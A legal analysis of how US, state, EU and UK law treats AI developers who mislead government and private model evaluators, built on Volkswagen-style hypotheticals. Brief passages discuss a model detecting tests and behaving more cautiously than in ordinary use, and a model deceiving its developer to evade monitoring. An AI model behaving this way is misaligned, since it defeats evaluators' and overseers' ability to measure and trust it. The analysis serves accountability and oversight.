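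CAISI's predecessor signed the first of those agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Testers need these versions because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them.

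The White House expanded this arrangement on June 2, 2026, with an executive order on models that are unusually good at hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the framework voluntary in form but considers the institutions it creates significant.

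On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls on a model's abilities and behavior, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

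The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the White House agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. No deadline applies to the auditors' work.

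| Arrangement | What the developer provides | What obliges it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, from 2024 | Models for testing, before and after release | The agreement it chose to sign |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Nothing, because the framework is voluntary |
| White House Accord of September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | A pledge that Trump called "morally binding" |

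None of the three compels a developer to report on a model or wait for approval. The federal government came closest to a compulsory system in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the Accord's signatories accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Until Congress or an agency does so, breaking a pledge is not in itself a federal crime.

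The White House task force that oversees the Accord is part of the executive branch, so § 1001 can apply when a company lies to it about keeping the pledge. If an executive told the task force that the company had hired an auditor, knowing that it had not, prosecutors could bring charges over the false statement, though not over the failure to hire one. A false announcement on the company's website would be harder to charge under § 1001 because the company would be addressing the public.

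### A false sentence to CAISI

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer sends CAISI a version with extra training to refuse hacking requests, training that the release version will not have. The head of the company's testing team knows about the difference, but writes to CAISI: "This is the same model that we will release next month." When CAISI's testers ask the model to write attack code, it mostly refuses, so they conclude that it would be of little use to hackers.

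Supplying a version that differs from the public one is not a crime in itself, but a statement that hides the difference may be. CAISI regularly tests versions that the public will never use, although these usually have fewer safeguards than the public version, not more. If the company had described its version accurately, CAISI could have asked for another one or allowed for the difference.

Jurisdiction should be the easiest element of § 1001 to prove. Under *Rodgers*, CAISI does not need the power to make a binding decision about the model. Testing commercial models is central to CAISI's work, and NIST says the center's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Congress also gave NIST a role in AI standards and measurement in a 2020 statute, so the developer could not plausibly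 claim that the testing was outside the agency's authorized work.

The developer has a better argument about materiality. Its lawyers could say that the sentence had no decision to influence, because CAISI cannot stop a release. But CAISI does decide what further tests to run, which weaknesses to raise with the developer and what to tell the rest of the government. Officials from other agencies take part in its evaluations and give feedback through a task force that it convenes. A false description of the model could affect each of CAISI's decisions.

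The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has gone further. In *United States v. Moore* (2010), a man signed a false name for a package that contained drugs. The court held that a statement is material if it could influence either a particular agency decision or "any other function" of the agency. The false name was material because it could have interfered with the Postal Service's tracking of packages. Measuring what a model can do is a function of CAISI. Courts in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters, and California, where many developers are based, do not have to follow *Moore*. But they would probably find the sentence material under the narrower test too.

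Evidence that CAISI's findings matter in practice helps prosecutors, but they need to use it with some care. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made specific security improvements as a result of the center's testing, but those were the companies' decisions, and § 1001 concerns a lie's effect on the government. The effect of a lie to the NSA under the June order would be harder to dispute, because the NSA's director has to decide whether a model is covered, and a version that refuses to hack could fall below the threshold.

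Recent events at CAISI slightly help the defense. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A defense lawyer could ask whether anyone would have acted on the test results. But the legal question is whether the lie was capable of having an influence, so prosecutors would not need to show that an official read the results. If the results now go to the White House, they could also reach more powerful officials than before.

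### What "the same model" means

The charge is most likely to fail because prosecutors cannot prove that the company's statement was false or that the company knew it was false. Two versions of a model can have identical weights, the numbers it learned in training, but behave differently because the company gives them different standing instructions or puts a filter in front of one. Engineers might reasonably call these the same model.

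In the example, the extra training changed the weights, so the sentence is false even in the engineers' sense. If the company had instead used the same weights for both versions and added an instruction to the test version to refuse anything related to hacking, the team's head could argue that the sentence was literally true, as Samuel Bronston did about his answer on Swiss bank accounts. He could also call an expert on how engineers use the word "model", as David Safavian won the right to do about contracting. Prosecutors would answer that CAISI clearly wanted to know how the released product would behave. Under the reasoning in *Thompson*, jurors should judge the sentence in context, and if CAISI had asked about safeguards in an email exchange, the technical reading would be hard to believe.

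CAISI can avoid most of this argument by asking more precise questions. For example, it could ask a developer to confirm in writing that the weights, instructions and filters match those planned for release, and to list any that do not. A false answer would be much easier to prosecute than a vague reassurance.

The sentence is also partly a prediction. If the company really intended to release the cautious version and changed its mind a week later, the sentence was honest when written, and the change of plan does not make it a lie. The company would have to correct it only if something required a correction, such as a specific term in its agreement with CAISI. A developer that repeated its assurance after changing its plans would be in the same position as Boeing's two pilots, who kept relying on a description of MCAS that they knew was out of date.

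Finally, prosecutors must show that the author knew lying to CAISI was unlawful. An employee might say he thought the rules were different in a voluntary program. *Brogan* establishes that they are not, but jurors could still believe that a particular engineer did not know this. An executive who had legal advice on the agreement would find that difficult to claim.

### Can deceit obstruct a voluntary test?

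If the head of testing and the engineer who prepared the cautious version agreed to mislead CAISI, prosecutors could also charge them with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The email would be the overt act. Prosecutors would have to identify a lawful government function that the two were trying to obstruct, and the defense would reply that nobody can obstruct a test the company was free to refuse.

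The Supreme Court's cotton case, *Haas*, supports treating lies to CAISI as fraud. The Department of Agriculture's function in that case was to publish accurate figures, not to grant or refuse anything, and CAISI's job of measuring AI models is similar. A developer doesn't have to submit its model for testing, but if it does and lies about the model, it corrupts the measurement. *Concord Management* supports the same conclusion, because under that ruling a lie can be deceitful even if no rule required the speaker to tell the agency anything.

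The theory is still riskier here than it was against Volkswagen. EPA's power to refuse a certificate came directly from the Clean Air Act, while CAISI's evaluations rest largely on instructions from the Commerce Secretary and agreements with companies. A judge who shared the Second Circuit's doubts about the defraud clause might be reluctant to extend it to an informal technical exchange. But the false sentence makes the case much safer than one based on general uncooperativeness, and § 371 covers obstruction of any lawful function of a federal agency. If prosecutors had to choose one charge, § 1001 would be simpler because it does not require an agreement and carries the same five-year maximum.

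Prosecutors might also be able to bring a heavier charge under § 1519. On the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of that statute in Saffarinia's case, a spreadsheet of invented test results for CAISI could qualify as a false entry. But the law required Saffarinia to file the form he falsified. Treating a voluntary email to testers as a 20-year offense would be a considerable step when § 1001 covers the same lie directly.

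### When the facts are less clear

If the company sends CAISI the real release version and describes it correctly, but doesn't mention an internal test in which the model wrote working attack code, it has said nothing false. Under *Safavian* and *Concord Management*, prosecutors could charge the omission only if the company had a legal duty to disclose the test. The June order and the Accord impose no duty to report bad results to the government. An agreement with CAISI might impose one, but NIST lists no such term in its announcement, and courts could disagree about whether a voluntary contract can create a duty that prosecutors can enforce.

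Volkswagen had such a duty and could not have relied on this defense, but the AI developer probably can. The result would change if CAISI asked for all the company's hacking tests and the company sent only the favorable ones with the words "here are our results". That answer would be false in context because it implies that the company sent everything CAISI asked for.

If the head of testing is the only person who knows about the extra training, there is no conspiracy, but he can still be guilty under § 1001 for the sentence he wrote. The company can also be guilty if he was doing his job and meant to help the company, even if every executive believed CAISI had the right version.

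The person who makes a false statement may not know it is false. An engineer could quietly swap the versions and let a colleague on the policy team tell CAISI, in good faith, that they were the same. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), someone who willfully causes another person to do an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is as guilty as if he had done it. Prosecutors could therefore charge the engineer with the false statement even though he never wrote to CAISI.

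**The lie goes to an auditor.** Section 2(b) could matter more once the Accord's outside auditors begin work. Suppose the head of testing gives an auditor the cautious version and says it is the release model. The auditor reports that it tested the release model, and the company sends the report to CAISI. The auditor believes what it wrote, but the head of testing caused a false statement to reach a federal agency.

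Prosecutors have used this theory in campaign finance cases. In *United States v. Hsia* (1999), a fundraiser allegedly arranged for political donations in other people's names, which led the campaigns to report the wrong donors to the Federal Election Commission. The D.C. Circuit allowed the charges under §§ 2(b) and 1001 to proceed. It required proof that the defendant knew the statements would be false and intentionally caused someone else to make them. In *Curran*, the Third Circuit had also required proof that the defendant knew the campaign treasurers had a duty to report and that his own conduct was unlawful.

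Campaign treasurers must report to the commission, but the Accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Under either approach, prosecutors would therefore have to show that the report went on to the government and that the head of testing meant or expected it to. That would be easy if the company had hired the auditor to satisfy CAISI, or if the head of testing had helped prepare the copy for the White House. If he thought the report would stay with the board, § 2(b) is a poor fit, and a defraud charge would run into the same problem as in *Licciardi*, the wine grape case.

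**The model changes its own behavior.** A model may detect that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than it does for ordinary users, even if nobody at the company planned it. The effect resembles that of the Volkswagen software, but the charges discussed here require a person who knew the truth and deceived someone about it. If nobody at the company knew, its statement that CAISI had the release version is true, and nobody has lied about how the model behaves. If employees have seen the effect in their own tests and tell CAISI that its results are representative of ordinary use, prosecutors could base a charge on that assurance and use the internal test records to show what the employees knew. Their case would be stronger if the engineers had trained the model to spot CAISI's tests, since that would be evidence of an intent to deceive.

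### Which of Volkswagen's charges drop out

The emissions cases rested on a system of compulsory paperwork that federal AI testing does not have.

| Emissions cases | Federal AI testing | Consequence for prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer had to file an application disclosing its emission controls | The developer supplies a model by agreement | They have no equivalent of the Clean Air Act's false-document felony, and most omissions are lawful |
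| EPA published its test and set a numerical limit | CAISI chooses its tests and issues no pass or fail | They need to prove exactly what the company said, as there is no standard that it claimed to meet |
| The manufacturer could not sell cars without a certificate | The developer can release the model whatever CAISI finds | They cannot easily connect a lie to CAISI with money from customers |
| The cars passed through customs with false labels | A model offered online has no customs entry | They cannot charge import fraud or smuggling |

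The lack of a certificate makes the biggest difference to the penalty, because the certificate linked Volkswagen's lies to EPA with the buyers' money. An AI company collects its customers' subscriptions with or without a CAISI test. Unless it also misleads the customers, its lie to CAISI may not have been a means of obtaining anyone's money. CAISI's wasted time would not help prosecutors prove fraud, for the reason the Supreme Court gave in *Kelly*, the case of the closed bridge lanes.

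If the company were convicted only under § 1001, prosecutors would find it hard to calculate its gain from a favorable report that it did not need. Without a gain or loss figure, the maximum fine is $500,000 per count, which is very little for a leading AI developer. A conviction would therefore matter mainly for the felony record, any probation or monitor, and possible prison time for the individuals involved.

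CAISI and the NSA have no fixed test, so they can change their tests and keep them secret, unlike EPA, which publishes its driving schedules. A developer would therefore find it harder to prepare a model for a particular test. This doesn't protect the government if the developer controls which version of the model the testers receive, as in the example.

### Would the threat of prosecution discourage disclosure?

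A developer can avoid the risk of lying to CAISI by never talking to it. If the developer cooperates, its engineers will have many informal conversations about systems they do not fully understand, and any of their statements might look false a year later. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the company to stay out of the program, or to send the model with as little explanation as possible. CAISI would then lose the candid technical help it needs, and the government has no power to compel companies to provide it. The commentary on Gregory Craig's case raised similar concerns about voluntary submissions.

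The worry is reasonable, but it is weaker than it first appears. Section 1001 applied to voluntary statements long before CAISI existed, and at least five leading developers signed agreements anyway. The law does not punish honest mistakes, and a company can usually decline to answer a question without breaking it. The threat of prosecution discourages knowingly false answers, which are of no use to CAISI. A false report may even be worse than none, because officials could stop looking for a danger they believe CAISI has ruled out.

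Companies also have reasons to stay in the program that have little to do with criminal law. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to prepare for the classified benchmarks and to consider allowing for the 30-day access period in their release plans. The firm expects the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A developer that withdrew because it feared a false-statement charge would have to explain that decision to the officials who might write the rules for that oversight.

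The concern is stronger for half-truths and for the harsher statutes. If prosecutors treated every incomplete technical answer as concealment, or used § 1519 to threaten engineers with 20 years in prison, even an honest company would have good reason to say less. Possible political pressure adds to the risk. ABC News quoted critics who fear that closer White House control could distort CAISI's findings in the industry's favor, while a company on bad terms with an administration might fear that officials would treat its mistakes too harshly.

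Aviation has a workable compromise, in which the Federal Aviation Administration runs voluntary programs that let airline employees report safety problems, including their own errors, generally without punishment. The protection does not cover intentional falsification. CAISI could similarly give developers a set period to correct anything they had told it, and keep a written record of the few facts it most relies on, such as which version of the model it received. It could not promise immunity, because only the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, but a prompt correction would be good evidence that the original error was honest.

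## Misleading state regulators, foreign institutes and private evaluators

A developer that lies to CAISI about its model risks prosecution under § 1001 because CAISI is part of the federal government. If it tells the same lie to California, EU or UK officials, or to a private research group, prosecutors usually can't use § 1001 or the defraud clause, which protects only the United States. The developer then mainly faces civil fines under two state laws and an EU regulation, or a claim for breach of contract.

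### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten act closely follows California's wording.

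| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What large developers publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model that summarizes the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The same, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject |
| What large developers send privately | Summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
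| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the laws list, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or expert-level help with a biological weapon.

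These laws create some of the disclosure duties that federal testing lacks, but they leave gaps. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception is a reportable incident only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company that finds its model behaving better under test than in ordinary use may therefore not have to report it.

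### The clauses on false statements

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their own framework. New York's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, contains the same two prohibitions.

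California's prohibitions are broader than § 1001. They cover misleading statements, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that its answer was literally true, as Samuel Bronston did. They also do not require the attorney general to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The exception covers a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless assurance can break the law. An engineer who told CAISI that a model was safe without checking the test results would probably not be guilty under § 1001, but the company could owe a civil penalty in California.

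The prohibitions also apply no matter who hears the statement. Each of the charges against Volkswagen required a particular audience, such as EPA, customs or buyers. But a false claim about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53 whether the company makes it to the Office of Emergency Services, to a private evaluator or on its website. The clause is therefore the most useful American rule against lying to private evaluators, though the state legislature did not write it specifically for them.

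The weakness of SB 53 is that the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) limits its penalty, up to $1 million, to large frontier developers. A well-funded startup that trains a frontier model before it has $500 million in revenue is still forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, but it faces no penalty under SB 53 if it does. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) leaves the same gap in the RAISE Act. California's attorney general could try to penalize such a startup under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The state is already using that law in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

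A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. California and New York had both considered much larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 reduced California's maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

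Neither act creates a crime. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) sets a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to correct false information in that statement.

General state criminal law might still apply to documents a company files with an agency. In New York, knowingly filing a false document with a public office to defraud the state is a felony punishable by up to four years in prison. California Penal Code section 115 makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, although a defendant could argue that a summary of safety tests is not an instrument. Neither offense would cover a false statement that appears only on a company's website.

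### The first complaint, and the federal challenge

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without extra safeguards that the company's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce an investigation.

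OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute was over whether the framework required the safeguards for every model with that level of hacking ability or only for those that could also work autonomously for long periods. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. In a post that Fortune quoted, he complained that OpenAI seemed to be calling its own criteria ambiguous.

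An ambiguous framework makes a violation harder to prove. It also makes a public claim of compliance look more reasonable, as the good-faith exception requires. Volkswagen could not have defended its diesels this way because EPA set the emissions limit, whereas under SB 53 the developer writes the standard. The Midas Project answered that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That seems like good practice, but the statute does not expressly require it.

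No penalty under SB 53 has become public. California is preparing to enforce its AI laws more actively, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building up a team of AI specialists in early 2026, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

The federal government may try to stop such enforcement. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, little more than a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a federal statute or the Constitution already overrides it. Congress could override both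 acts directly, and Bonta has warned against giving it exclusive authority over AI.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a company's testing agreement with CAISI required it to keep a classified finding secret, the company could argue that, under the second exception, it did not have to describe that finding in its report to California.

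### When a lie to a state is also a federal crime

Section 1001 covers false statements about any matter "within the jurisdiction" of the federal government, including statements made to people who do not work for it. In the late 1980s Gerald Wright, who managed a water treatment plant at Lake Tenkiller in Oklahoma, sent the county health department monthly figures for how cloudy the water was, but he had not taken or analyzed the samples. He pleaded guilty to three counts under § 1001 but kept the right to appeal. He argued that he had lied to local officials, not to EPA, and for the appeal the prosecution accepted that he would testify he had never known EPA was involved.

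The Tenth Circuit upheld Wright's conviction in *United States v. Wright* (1993), and Judge Anderson's opinion gave several reasons. EPA's own regulations required the daily measurements and the monthly reports. EPA had let Oklahoma take the lead in enforcing drinking water standards but kept the power to enforce them itself. It audited the state's program and inspected a random sample of the reports. It also gave the state between $500,000 and $700,000 a year, depending partly on how well the program did. Wright's ignorance of these facts was no defense. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result on similar facts in *United States v. White* (2001).

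The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had taken a narrower approach in *Facchini* (1989), a case about people who lied to Oregon to get unemployment benefits. It required a "direct relationship" between the false statement and an authorized function of a federal agency. As the court later summarized the outcome in *United States v. Atalig*, the lies were a federal matter only for the defendants who had received federal money. Oregon had paid the others out of its own funds, although the federal Labor Department had approved the state's program and helped pay to administer it.

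*Wright* would probably have been decided the same way under *Facchini*. The Tenth Circuit said the standard made no difference, because the federal government had set the rule that Wright broke and could have enforced it. In *Facchini*, the Labor Department had no power over who received Oregon's money.

The sharper conflict is with the Eleventh Circuit, which upheld a conviction for lying to obtain benefits from Georgia, even though federal money paid only for administering the program. In 1991, Justice Byron White wanted the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement, but the court declined to hear the case. White pointed out that the defendant might have been convicted for conduct that was not a federal crime and would not have led to a conviction in the Ninth Circuit.

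*Facchini* still allows prosecutions when a state agency is carrying out federal policy. Cory King, who managed a large farm in Idaho, told a state agricultural inspector that a buried valve fed an irrigation system, when it actually let water run into a well. Judge Fletcher's opinion in *United States v. King* (2011) applied the direct-relationship test and upheld his § 1001 conviction. Injecting water into a deep well without a permit from Idaho was a federal crime, and King lied to defeat an investigation into whether he had done so. The opinion also relied on *Oren* (1990), in which a man sent a forged purchase offer to a private land trust. The trust was expected to resell the land to the National Park Service, so the forgery could have led the government to overpay.

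Volkswagen's lies to CARB look more like *Wright* and *King* than like the first half of *Facchini*, because CARB's work fed into EPA's.

### Do the state AI laws have a federal link?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack the features that made *Wright* a federal case. No federal statute sets the standards they enforce, no federal agency has handed its powers to the states, and neither act depends on federal money. A false safety summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services is therefore unlikely to violate § 1001 today.

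Prosecutors could cite a remark in *Wright* that a state agency's use of federal funds is generally enough on its own to bring a lie to that agency under federal law. The Office of Emergency Services handles large amounts of federal disaster aid. But that reading would make almost any lie to almost any state agency a federal crime, and the Ninth Circuit would ask how the disaster aid related to an AI model.

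Two parts of the state laws could create a stronger link. One lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government. Suppose California sends a developer's false report to CAISI, which uses it to decide what to test. *Oren* would help prosecutors, because the forger in that case never wrote to the Park Service himself. *Facchini* would help the developer if forwarding was only a possibility when it filed the report. The prosecutors' case would be much stronger if California routinely forwarded every report and developers knew it. Since *Atalig*, prosecutors in the Ninth Circuit do not have to prove which federal agency had jurisdiction, only that the executive branch did.

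The other part lets developers meet the state's incident-reporting requirement by complying with a federal system instead. Each state may designate a federal law, regulation or even guidance document that is at least as strict as its own rule. If the federal system required reports to a federal agency, a false report would violate § 1001 directly, without any dispute over *Facchini*. New York would also require a copy of the report. The federal government does not currently require incident reports for AI models, but voluntary guidance from CAISI might qualify.

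### The European Commission's fines

The European Union punishes false information much more heavily than either state. Its AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, including the models behind the leading chatbots. The European Commission supervises these providers through its AI Office. Article 91 allows it to formally request documents and information, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

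Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in this process, ignores a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties on providers took effect.

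Three features make the European rule easier to enforce than § 1001. Negligence is enough, so the Commission does not have to prove intent to deceive. The rule covers incomplete answers, so a developer that left out its worst hacking tests could not rely on its right to remain silent. And the Commission must state in a formal request what information it wants and warn of the fines, which leaves less room to dispute what was asked. The rule is harder to apply to an informal conversation with the AI Office, because Article 101 deals with false information alongside formal requests under Article 91.

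Fines under Article 101 fall on the company, and the article does not provide for prison, so an executive who approves a false answer to the AI Office risks less personally than one who approves the same answer to CAISI. US prosecutors could not easily add a charge of their own. The Supreme Court held in *Pasquantino* (2005), a case about unpaid Canadian liquor taxes, that the wire fraud statute can protect a foreign government's money. But an AI Office decision about a model is not property, just as EPA's certificate was not.

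### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests models before and after release but, like CAISI, has no statutory power to demand a model or an answer, so its access depends on agreements with developers.

English law has no general crime of lying to the government. The main charge would be fraud by false representation under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, which carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that someone dishonestly made an untrue or misleading statement, knew that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and intended by making it to gain money or other property or to cause someone else to lose it.

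A developer that secretly gave the institute a more cautious model than the one it meant to release could easily satisfy the first part of that test. Proving an intended gain would be harder, because the developer can sell the model whatever the institute concludes, and a better reputation is not property. The case would be stronger if, for example, the sales team planned to show the institute's favorable findings to a bank that was deciding whether to buy the model. The Fraud Act does not expressly require that the person deceived be the one who loses money, so British prosecutors could avoid a question on which American courts disagree.

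If two or more people agreed to the deception, prosecutors could consider the common-law crime of conspiracy to defraud, which also carries up to 10 years. This crime closely resembles the American defraud clause. In *Welham* (1960), a man who had signed forged hire-purchase agreements as a witness claimed he had meant only to mislead officials who enforced limits on credit. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was still an intent to defraud, because fraud could consist of deceiving someone into acting against a public duty. The case concerned a forgery statute, but in *Withers* (1974) the judges accepted the same idea for conspiracy. It is uncertain whether a scientist who unknowingly reports a misleading test result has acted against a public duty. A court might well limit the idea to officials who enforce rules or grant permissions.

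Companies are also harder to convict of fraud in England than in the United States, because a company's guilt in England generally depends on the conduct of its senior managers rather than its ordinary employees. Since September 2025, however, a large organization can be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that an employee commits for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

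A lie to the British institute could still be a federal crime in the United States if a US agency is also running the test. In 2024 the institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A developer that misdescribes its model in a joint test is also misleading a US agency, so § 1001 applies as usual.

### Lies to private evaluators

METR and Apollo Research are private organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, including attempts to deceive their developers. If a developer gives METR a false description of its model and neither shares the results with anyone else, the matter is not within federal jurisdiction and § 1001 does not apply. Under *Tanner*, the defraud clause does not apply either.

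That changes if the results reach an agency, as they did in El Reno, Oklahoma. Fulton, who managed the town's wastewater plant, treated samples with bleach, diluted them and hid the bleach before sealing them in a certified laboratory's official containers. The laboratory honestly measured what it received and found very little *E. coli*. Fulton then reported its results to EPA and the state as if they described the plant's real wastewater. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a federal judge sentenced him to two years' probation and a $10,000 fine.

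An AI developer would be doing much the same if it gave METR an unusually cautious model to test and then sent METR's report to CAISI as evidence about the model available to the public. Prosecutors would charge the developer for its own statement to CAISI, so they would not need to treat METR as a federal body. If METR sent the report to CAISI instead, prosecutors would have to rely on § 2(b), as with the auditors under the White House Accord.

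**Wire fraud.** The evaluator is usually hard to treat as the victim, because the developer is rarely trying to obtain its money or property. Wasting its researchers' time is not enough under *Kelly*, and if a prosecutor argued that its favorable opinion was property, the defense could raise the objection that succeeded in *Cleveland*.

The evaluator could be a victim if the developer tricked it into sharing its secret test questions, for example by promising to use them only to check for errors and then training the model on them. But after the Second Circuit's OpenSea decision, prosecutors in New York would have to show that the questions had commercial value to the evaluator, which may be difficult if the evaluator is a nonprofit that does not sell its tests.

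Prosecutors are more likely to name as victims the people who relied on the evaluation and paid money. The closest precedent is the Temple University case, in which the dean deceived a magazine and students paid tuition. If a developer gets a good report by cheating and uses it to sell the model, its customers are in a similar position. In the Ninth Circuit, prosecutors would need evidence that the company also meant to deceive the customers, but a sales presentation quoting the report would usually provide it.

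### What the evaluators' agreements provide

Criminal law protects private evaluators weakly, so their contracts with developers matter more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff members access similar to its employees' and compared them to bank examiners who work on site. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

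OpenAI described a wider but more divided arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access of this kind makes some lies much harder to tell. An evaluator who receives only a model has to trust the developer's description of it, but one who can also read internal messages and test records may discover that the company prepared a special version. Limiting the scope of access leaves more room for deception, because a company could keep damaging evidence in a part of the business that no evaluator is examining.

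A developer could also use redaction to deceive readers, by calling an embarrassing result confidential so that the rest of the report looks favorable. If the result concerned catastrophic risk and the company then cited the redacted report as proof of safety, California's attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they must publish, but they have to describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Evaluators could ask for the same terms in their contracts.

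An evaluator that discovers a developer lied to it can publish what it found, subject to any redactions, or stop working with the developer. It can also sue if the developer promised accurate information in their contract, but its financial loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. The developer probably worries more about a damaging report than about being sued.

Bank examiners in the United States work for government agencies, and corruptly obstructing a federal examination of a bank is a crime with a maximum of five years in prison (18 U.S.C. § 1517). Private AI evaluators are more like the accountants who audit public companies, who also work outside government. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids a company's directors and officers to make materially false or misleading statements to these accountants, and a willful violation can be a crime. Congress could protect AI evaluators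 in the same way.

The accounting rule against lying to auditors works partly because public companies must have their accounts audited. AI developers, however, choose whether to let METR evaluate them. If lying to an evaluator became a crime but evaluation remained optional, a developer worried about prosecution could stop inviting evaluators.

### The same lie, told to different people

| Who is deceived | Most likely charge or penalty | Maximum | Best defense |
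|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI or another federal tester | § 1001, or the defraud clause if two or more people agreed to lie | 5 years in prison | The statement was literally true, or the speaker did not know that lying was unlawful |
| A state agency running a federal program | § 1001, as in *Wright* | 5 years in prison | The lie had no direct relationship to a federal function (*Facchini*) |
| California officials | Civil penalty under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The statement was made in good faith and was reasonable |
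| New York officials, from 2027 | Civil penalty under the RAISE Act; possibly a state felony for a false filing | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; 4 years in prison for the felony | The same for the civil penalty; no intent to defraud the state for the felony |
| The European Commission | Fine under Article 101 of the AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company was not even negligent, or had received no formal request |
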